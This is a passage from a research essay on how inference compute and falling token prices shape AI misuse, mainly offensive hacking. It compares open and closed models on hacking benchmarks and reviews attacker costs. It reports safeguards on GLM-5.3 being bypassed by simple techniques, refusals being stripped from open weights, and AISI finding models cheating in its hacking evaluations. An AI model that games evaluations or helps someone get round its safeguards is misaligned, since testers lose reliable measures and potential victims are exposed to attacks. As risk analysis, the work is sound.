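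A misuser, though, may care more about control over the model than about the saving. Zhang points out that people who hold a model's weights can train away its safety behaviour and disable outside monitoring, and that the developer can't withdraw the model. These advantages don't depend on the price of inference, so Ord's argument applies better to a company that wants to run a rival service on stolen weights than to a group that needs a model without safeguards.

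Ord also argues that more models become good enough for people who need only a few hard tasks done. They could use 100,000 times more inference than normal on each task. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer at that level costs $1,000. An individual might pay that once, but a fraudster who needed 10,000 such answers would have to pay $10 million.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on the same shift, puts more weight on the restraining effect. It argues that terrorists who stole a leading model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from it. If a state stole the weights, a rival with more chips and electricity could still get more out of the same model. This argument is persuasive if a harmful task costs millions of dollars to run, but much less so if it costs a few hundred. The essay also says theft could become easier,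 because a model that relies on inference may have fewer parameters than an equally capable one that doesn't, leaving less data to copy.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that inference compute narrows the gap between closed models and those that anyone can download. In its first example, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using a new method for combining many attempts. In its second, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. If such results carry over to harmful tasks, a misuser could avoid a closed model's safeguards by running an open model for longer.

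Both examples come from benchmarks. Users of closed models can run them for longer too, so the gap may persist even as both kinds of model improve. Whether the gap matters depends on the harm. Someone attacking a well-defended company may need a better model than the defenders have, while someone who needs one particular answer only needs a model good enough to give it.

Goemans and colleagues describe three sources of ability outside the model, one of which is inference. Another is the software built around a model, such as tools that let it search and test code. Developing that software takes some expertise, but once somebody publishes a working design, others can copy it for free, which helps people with little money. The third is restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised hardware, which mostly help states. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data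 improved performance by the same amount as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have.

The paper also considers the objection that the underlying model still limits what any of these additions can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations did use leading models. The paper's reply is that the abilities available to everyone are rising, so more people can reach dangerous outcomes even if the leading models remain the most capable. The objection and the reply can both be right, because the first concerns the most that anyone can do and the second concerns how many people can do a given thing.

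### How quickly prices fall

The argument that expensive inference limits dangerous abilities to the rich holds only while that inference stays expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

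If inference costs fell 13-fold a year, a harmful task that cost $1 million when a model first managed it would cost $1,000 after 2.7 years. Ruiloba Portilla's post gives a median fall of 73-fold a year, at which rate it would take 1.6 years. Nearly all the European terrorist plots cost $50,000 or less, and the task would drop below that amount after about 14 months at the first rate and 8 months at the second.

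Timing may explain much of the difference between the two rates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, close to Ruiloba Portilla's median, but only 4.7-fold a year by two years later. They suggest this may be because a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If the pace slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over those two years and then holds, the million-dollar task again takes about 2.7 years to reach $1,000. The 1.6-year figure assumes that the early pace never slows.

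Estimates of how fast inference costs fall also vary with the test and the level of performance. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, an earlier analysis, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. The method used to fit a trend line also makes a large difference. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* applies three standard methods to the same coding results and gets halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, equivalent to annual falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold.

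*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reaches a much lower figure from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjustment for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. At that rate, the million-dollar task would take more than nine years to fall to $1,000. The buyer's price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The adjustment for quality is uncertain. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated rate changed by 0.49 log points a year, a change two-thirds the size of the original estimate.

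Zhu's index describes prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could do a fixed job. A misuser with a fixed goal would also look for the cheapest model that works, so their 13-fold figure is probably the better guide. It may still overstate the fall in cost for a long operation. A reader named Mira commented on the article that open-ended work also involves retries, checking and human review, whose cost should fall more slowly. Nobody has tracked the price of a million-dollar task in this way, and the benchmark questions behind these estimates can cost less than a cent.

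Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may reflect subsidies rather than cheaper technology. A misuser who pays for a closed model benefits from the subsidy, but one who runs stolen or open weights on their own chips does not. Much of the fall is technical, however, and Epoch AI attributes it to smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient ways of running models, and models that need fewer steps to reach the same result.

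Eventually the model may fit on a home computer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several performance measures. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that rules aimed at large-scale computing can miss dangerous abilities that spread this way. Someone who already has a suitable card pays for little more than electricity, and no host sees how they use the model.

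A home computer is slow, though. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, it would take nearly 12 days to write 50 million tokens. Much of an agent's token budget goes to rereading earlier text, which is faster than writing new text, but a hundred long attempts could still take many months on one machine. Epoch AI's estimate is also based largely on exam questions and users' preferences between answers, which may overstate how well small models handle long tasks.

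### Obstacles other than the price of compute

Zhang classifies attackers by money, technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, access to equipment and facilities, and time. One imagined attacker is a graduate researcher in microbiology with less than $1,000, little experience of AI and several months to spend. Another is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million and rented infrastructure, but little knowledge of their target and only about a week. Cheaper inference might help both, but it wouldn't give the researcher more equipment or the criminals more time.

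Misuse that requires physical work depends least on the price of compute. Zhang cites research that identifies tacit knowledge, the kind people gain through practice, as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. Good advice from a model might make up for some lack of tacit knowledge, but a model can't supply restricted materials or a laboratory. A thousandfold fall in the price of inference should therefore matter more for hacking and fraud, where most of the work happens on computers, than for biological weapons.

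Attackers also differ in how long they can wait. Among 272 terrorism cases with usable dates, about a quarter took 20 days or less to plan, and another quarter took more than 285 days. A patient attacker could run a slow model at home or wait a year for a better one. But long operations give other people more chances to notice. In the security company Mandiant's data for 2025, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a computer system before anyone detected them.

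Unlike a failed attempt in a test, which only uses up tokens, a failed attempt on a real target can expose the attacker. Repeated attempts raise the chance of exposure in the same way they raise the chance of success. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of exposure, 100 attempts carry a 63% risk. An attacker who can search for weaknesses in a private copy of the target's software avoids most of that risk until the attack itself.

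## Experiments that give AI agents larger token budgets

A larger token budget helps an attacker only if the model uses the extra tokens productively. AISI has tested this by keeping the model fixed, because benchmark scores from different models reflect differences in training as well as in how long the models ran. Its testers let each attempt run up to a large token limit and record how many tokens each successful attempt used, which also gives the success rate at every smaller budget.

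### Fifty million tokens on hacking tasks

Testers used to stop agents early because longer attempts rarely improved results. Older models lost track of what they had tried, failed to recover from mistakes and got stuck. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each tested leading models released up to November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result.

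Both older and newer models succeeded more often with larger token budgets, and the recent ones benefited from 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers normally allowed. Models solved an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks at most, since AISI's full set has fewer than 80.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points, and another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens. Long runs were still cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average, and Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

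An attacker may use fewer tokens per success with a smaller budget for each attempt, even if fewer attempts succeed. In AISI's illustration, short attempts have a limit of 2 million tokens and succeed 5% of the time, which works out to at most 40 million tokens per success. Long attempts have a limit of 50 million and succeed 30% of the time, or at most 167 million tokens per success. The actual figures could be lower because a successful attempt can stop before the limit. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell at first as budgets grew, then rose once the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. A criminal with many possible targets would probably make short attempts and move on. Someone with one hard target may need long attempts, because separate 2-million-token attempts can't finish a task that takes 30 million.

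Running a model until it succeeds can be affordable even when its success rate is low. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs on a cryptography challenge, but each run cost $3.81, so each success cost $224. On a network challenge with a success rate of 4.16%, each run cost about $40 and each success $965. Irregular also argues that testers who report a failure should say how much they spent, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one that testers gave up on after $2.

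### Seven benchmarks under the same rules

Hacking might be unusually well suited to long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues therefore tested six models on five benchmarks outside security, and added AISI's existing results from two hacking benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same agent software and made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct, while in the other it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if a second model judged that it was repeating itself.

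The table compares the largest budget other testers typically use with the limit in this experiment. The last column is calculated from the other columns and adjusts for large differences in how much the budgets grew.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
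| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks using text commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FrontierMath scores rose 11.7 points with a tenfold increase in tokens, while HealthBench scores, which use a different scale, rose 0.3 with a 625-fold increase. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems. It also varied widely between models.

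TerminalBench's token budget grew by only 37%, which may be why the benefit appears small, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The effect is easier to see from a lower starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

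The hacking results came from 71 short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens and a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million. All ten models that AISI tested on the short tasks were still improving at the limit, as were three of the five that attempted the network attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped improving before the limit, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview also stopped improving, probably because it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

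### Being able to check the work

According to AISI, these differences arise because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. On FrontierMath, a model can write a program to test an idea, notice an error and try something else. On HealthBench, it replies to a conversation about someone's health and has no tools for testing its reply. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended in repetition before using up its 10 million tokens.

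Comparing the two feedback conditions tests this more directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, models also had no tools, so they couldn't run their own checks. Resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where models could run programs, feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether they eventually succeeded.

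Checking can't explain every result, though, because giving models scores as feedback didn't clearly help on HealthBench either. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks, or that the automated marking may not detect further improvement.

All these results count a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, which favours a model that submits many. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. Advice on laboratory work and HealthBench answers are both hard to check, but HealthBench covers ordinary medical conversations, so its results can't show how much running a model for longer would help with laboratory advice.

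### One long attempt or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed budget also has to choose between serial and parallel inference. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. The gains were largest on the two benchmarks where a user would find it hardest to tell which attempt was right.

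On the mathematics and software benchmarks, splitting the token budget into several attempts helped only near the token limit, because each attempt needed a lot of work to make progress. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting. Three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Long attempts eventually lose their advantage over repeated independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems where every submission received a score. It compared them with an imaginary agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. If that agent makes some number of attempts and then makes ten times as many again, the odds are ten to one that it beats its earlier best, whatever the problem. The real agents often improved faster than the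 imaginary one at first because they could build on earlier submissions, but by the end all four were improving more slowly than it.

On a shape-packing puzzle, one agent stopped benefiting from its own earlier work at 38 million tokens. According to the paper's ratings, three attempts splitting 100 million tokens would beat a single long attempt about 82% of the time and ten short attempts about 89% of the time. The ten short attempts had only 10 million tokens each, so they ended well before the agent reached that point.

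Expert human programmers showed the opposite pattern in contests lasting 10 to 14 days. Each doubling of their working time brought a larger improvement than the last, and in one contest the top ten overtook the agents within days. The researchers suggest that agents may commit early to one approach and then only refine it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports that its agents also spent extra compute refining the strategy they had started with. Extra tokens helped them on the easier benchmarks, but on the hardest, AIME 2025, about 14 million more tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance.

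### What a newer model adds

A newer model and a larger token budget can raise the same score in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement from one model generation to the next into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

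Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded the network attack because it is a single task. Under the fitted trend, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a hacking task of average difficulty within reach. On tasks it could do, the newest model succeeded about 22 points more often and used about a quarter as many tokens. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

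A misuser can make up for a model's inefficiency by buying more tokens and, where success is easy to recognise, for its unreliability by making more attempts. Extending a model's reach by spending more is harder. A larger budget helps to some degree, since models solved some tasks only after 10 million tokens. But the older models in this comparison already had 5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and still couldn't solve many tasks that their successors could. On hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains in reach were also largest on the harder tasks.

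These results are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set. An attacker who needs only one particular task done might therefore succeed with an older model where a newer one fails.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that the best models in its July 2026 analysis had a time horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

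This is partly because longer tasks require more work. AISI examined 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on each task, and found that they used more tokens on tasks that would take a person longer. AISI estimates that a task needs roughly thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

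AISI describes the relationship between tokens and task length as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Its figures are more consistent if the exponent describes how task length grows with tokens. Twenty times more tokens would then allow tasks at least eight times longer, close to the sevenfold increase from 2 hours to 14. If the exponent instead described how tokens grow with task length, a week-long task would need at most 10,000 times more tokens than a one-minute task, rather than the million or so in the rough guide.

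Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that inference scaling means spending more compute on a task of a given length. By that definition, an agent that uses ten times more tokens on a task ten times longer isn't an example, because it is doing more work at the same rate, as a human contractor would. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost, although it illustrated the argument with invented data.

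That fraction matters to a misuser who could hire an expert instead. At an assumed $100 an hour, 14 hours of expert work would cost $1,400, while each of AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost less than $60. A misuser could make more than 20 such attempts for the same money.

Very long tasks cost more. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, one attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many criminal groups could afford such an attempt, but an attacker with less than $1,000 could not. Epoch AI now allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt on this benchmark.

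### How training and inference multiply

AISI's time horizons show how the two kinds of compute work together. Alongside its estimate for the best models, AISI gives figures for one recent but less capable model:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Best models | 2 hours | 14 hours |

With the small token budget, the less capable model has a time horizon of 40 minutes and the best models have one of 2 hours. With the large budget, these rise to 4 hours and 14 hours. Inference can therefore substitute for training, since the less capable model with the large budget can do longer tasks than the best models with the small one. But the larger budget also widens the gap between them from 80 minutes to 10 hours. Better training triples the time horizon at the small budget, and the larger budget then multiplies it by seven,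 for a combined factor of 21. An attacker with a mediocre model can thus overtake one with a good model by spending more on inference, but only if the other attacker can't afford the large budget too.

The multiplier also seems to be growing. For models released over the year before the July analysis, AISI found that the exponential trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which means about 60% more doublings in the same period. While the small-budget horizon doubles three times, or 8-fold growth, the large-budget horizon doubles almost five times, or about 28-fold growth. Each new generation of models therefore increases what an attacker can get from a large inference budget, even if token prices stay the same.

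However, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, so the tasks couldn't show at what length it would begin to fail. Many of the human completion times are also experts' estimates rather than measurements. The evidence that larger token budgets help is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

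Support for the multiplying effect is weaker outside hacking. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget at which it began to succeed until it stopped improving. Newer models gained clearly more on the hacking tasks, on FrontierMath and on TerminalBench, but the other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. Even the FrontierMath and TerminalBench comparisons involve only six models, and a random ordering of those models would show a trend at least as strong about 7% of the time. Ruiloba Portilla also found no consistent trend in the gain per token, though that analysis covered mostly exam-style questions rather than agents.

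Newer models differ from older ones in data and methods as well as training compute, and AISI's experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models come closer to isolating training compute. The one trained with more compute gained more from extra tokens mainly on the harder benchmarks. If better methods explain much of the rest of newer models' larger gains from extra tokens, a limit on training FLOP would slow the multiplying effect but wouldn't stop it.

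### What the hacking tests leave out

Agents in AISI's simulated networks start with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. The networks also lack active defenders and defensive software, and AISI notes that agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. Mistakes in a long attempt therefore carry no risk of exposure, which probably makes large budgets look more useful than they would be against a live, well-defended target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders.

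The hacking tests also told agents when they had succeeded. A real intruder may not know whether stolen files are valuable or whether a defender planted them. Some recorded successes may not be genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Other features of the experiments make the models look weaker than they could be. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent program for every model and didn't tailor it to any benchmark. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound, since better software might get more out of the same tokens. An attacker with such software could do better than the tests suggest, at least on unmonitored targets.

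## Open and closed models compared at equal cost

Open-weight models usually cost less per token than the best closed ones, so the same budget covers longer or more attempts. Someone who can't use a leading closed model might therefore be able to compensate by running a weaker open one for longer. Researchers have tested this by giving open and closed models the same spending limits on attack and defence tasks.

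### Hacking puzzles with a spending cap

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. Each model made three attempts at each puzzle, 117 in all, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. An attempt that exceeded the cap counted as a failure. The researchers used the same attempts to calculate the success rate at a smaller budget of $0.80, as AISI did with tokens. They did the same for a defensive test, in which models answered questions about two attacks on a fictional company.

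| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 91.5% | 94.1% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

The larger budget halved GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek v4 Flash on the attack puzzles, from 15.4 to 7.7 points. But the open model still solved fewer puzzles with $2.10 than GPT-5.5 did with $0.80. It also averaged 145 commands per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and solved some puzzles only after more than 800. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, gained even more from the larger budget, so the benefit is not limited to open-weight models.

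Raising the cap added $18.45 to the bill for the open model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, and produced 12 more successes at about $1.50 each, compared with $0.34 each under the lower cap. Over the whole run, DeepSeek cost $0.48 per success and GPT-5.5 cost $0.39, so the open model's cheaper tokens didn't make it cheaper per success. (The paper's own figures are three times higher because they divide the cost of all three attempts by the number of puzzles solved.)

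A more heavily trained model can be the worse choice on a small budget. DeepSeek v4 Pro, the larger version, solved only 43.9% of the puzzles with a $0.75 cap. It averaged about 21 commands per attempt, probably because its tokens cost more and many attempts reached the cap.

### When a low score means no access

Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 0% on the same puzzles because it refused all 117 attempts before running any commands. It scored 88.4% on the defensive test, which it mostly agreed to do. The 0% score means that an ordinary customer who asked for help with these puzzles would have been refused, but it doesn't measure how well the model can hack. The test software ended each attempt at the first refusal, so the score also doesn't show what would happen if someone rephrased the request.

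Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show the difference between access and ability more clearly. In its first run, the model refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the other 11, scoring 9.4%. It scored 87.2% after the researchers' account passed OpenAI's identity checks. The checks may not explain the whole change, since the two runs took place at different times and the model's defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. For a misuser without a verified account, the relevant comparison is still DeepSeek v4 Flash's 86.4% against Sol's 9.4%.

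Open-weight models present much less of an obstacle. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one from the Chinese company Z.ai in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attack code. Anyone who runs their own copy can also remove the refusals.

### Investigating and detecting attacks

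On the defensive test, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra inference helps attack more reliably than defence. They suggest that on defensive questions the extra inference often goes to more searches after the agent has already missed the important record.

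The DeepSeek result only weakly supports that conclusion. The run with the doubled cap cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50, so money can't have been the main constraint. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 8 of the 93 attempts at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one. GPT-5.5 gained more from the larger budget on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6). The defensive questions have been public since 2017, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points without seeing any of the company's records, which suggests it had learned some of the answers in training.

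A larger study of defensive work found that message limits can greatly affect scores. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on 50 tasks from the CTI-REALM benchmark. In each task, an agent reads a report about a hacking campaign, searches a company's logs for traces of it and writes a rule that would detect it. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out scores zero on that task, even if it has completed some of the steps. DeepSeek v4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. With enough messages to finish every task, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 out of 1.

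With a limit of 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 and cost $2 for all 50 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open and closed models are level, because another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70. The best models of each kind were already level at 70 messages. The higher limit raised the scores of particular models that worked slowly, and part of their gain came from avoiding a harsh scoring rule.

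Extra turns may have helped because an agent can run a detection rule against the logs before submitting it, much as an attacker can test an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). GLM-5.3-flash tested its final query this way on 88% of tasks. The two studies don't establish that inference compute favours attackers in general, because each covers only one kind of defensive work and neither involves a live contest between an attacker and a defender.

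### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can also use a model's hacking ability on their own code. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs, 180 of them high-severity, that it fixed in Firefox 150. Open-weight models can do similar work. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

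Finding a bug is only the start of a defender's costs. Pesoli and colleagues give the cost of each fix that a software project accepts as

(G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

A defender who uses a model to find security flaws pays to generate reports of possible flaws, check them, prepare fixes, and review and release the fixes. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at an inference cost of $10 each, and one in five describes a real flaw. If labor costs $100 an hour, checking a report takes one hour, and preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix takes ten, the total is $310,000 for 200 fixes, or $1,550 each. Halving the price of inference would save the defender only $25 per fix, less than 2%.

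Attackers don't pay to repair anything and may need only one usable flaw. Inference is probably a larger share of their costs than of defenders' costs, so cheaper inference could help attackers more. But attackers have to turn the flaw into an attack that works reliably on a real target, and a defender's fix stops every attacker who would have used that flaw.

Defenders may also get the best models first. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the company initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The researchers also report that about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic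 competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but government testers have also measured how long defenders' head start lasts.

### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and as those released nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI first ran the short tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed every model 20 times more, or 50 million, on a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model, so the gap did not change.

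An attacker with a fixed sum of money could run the open model for more tokens than the closed one. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus attempt would therefore cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates are based on advertised prices, and hosts may charge more.

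Even 70 attempts would be of little use if they all failed at the same point. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. An attacker might be able to make up for poor planning with better agent software or some human direction, but a lack of hacking skill would be harder to fix.

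Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got further with the same token limit. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The testers had turned off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability more than users' access to it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

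If those success rates held, a patient attacker could reach a 95% chance of success with Kimi K3 by making 29 attempts, compared with three or four for the best closed models. But Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%, so the number needed could be far higher or lower than 29.

The difference was greater on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the leading models reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. In the Cybench comparison, however,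 Kimi K3 solved 86.3% of the puzzles, about 8 percentage points below GPT-5.5. A benchmark of fairly short puzzles can make an open model look almost equal to models that are far better at the most damaging work.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the firm's best result for an open model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

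*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's combined hacking index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI found in May that leading open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. Neither estimate supports a lag of much more than half a year, but they use different tests and models, so they can't show whether the gap in hacking is growing or shrinking.

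### Where training still decides

More inference compute comes closest to closing the gap between open and closed models on tasks that an open model can already do some of the time and whose results are easy to check, such as competition puzzles and detection rules. Differences in training show most on long projects and difficult exploits. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored within two points of Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions (91.4% against 92.9%) and on one set of competition mathematics problems (98.6% against 99.5%). It scored about half as high on rewriting whole programs in another language (41.7% against 80.1%) and just over a third as high on ExploitBench (21.4% against 57.2%).

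AISI's tests of long attacks gave each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. At AISI's estimated prices, $85 would buy about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro. A test at that budget would show whether the model stays stuck or eventually gets through. The stalls make a large improvement from longer attempts seem unlikely but don't rule it out.

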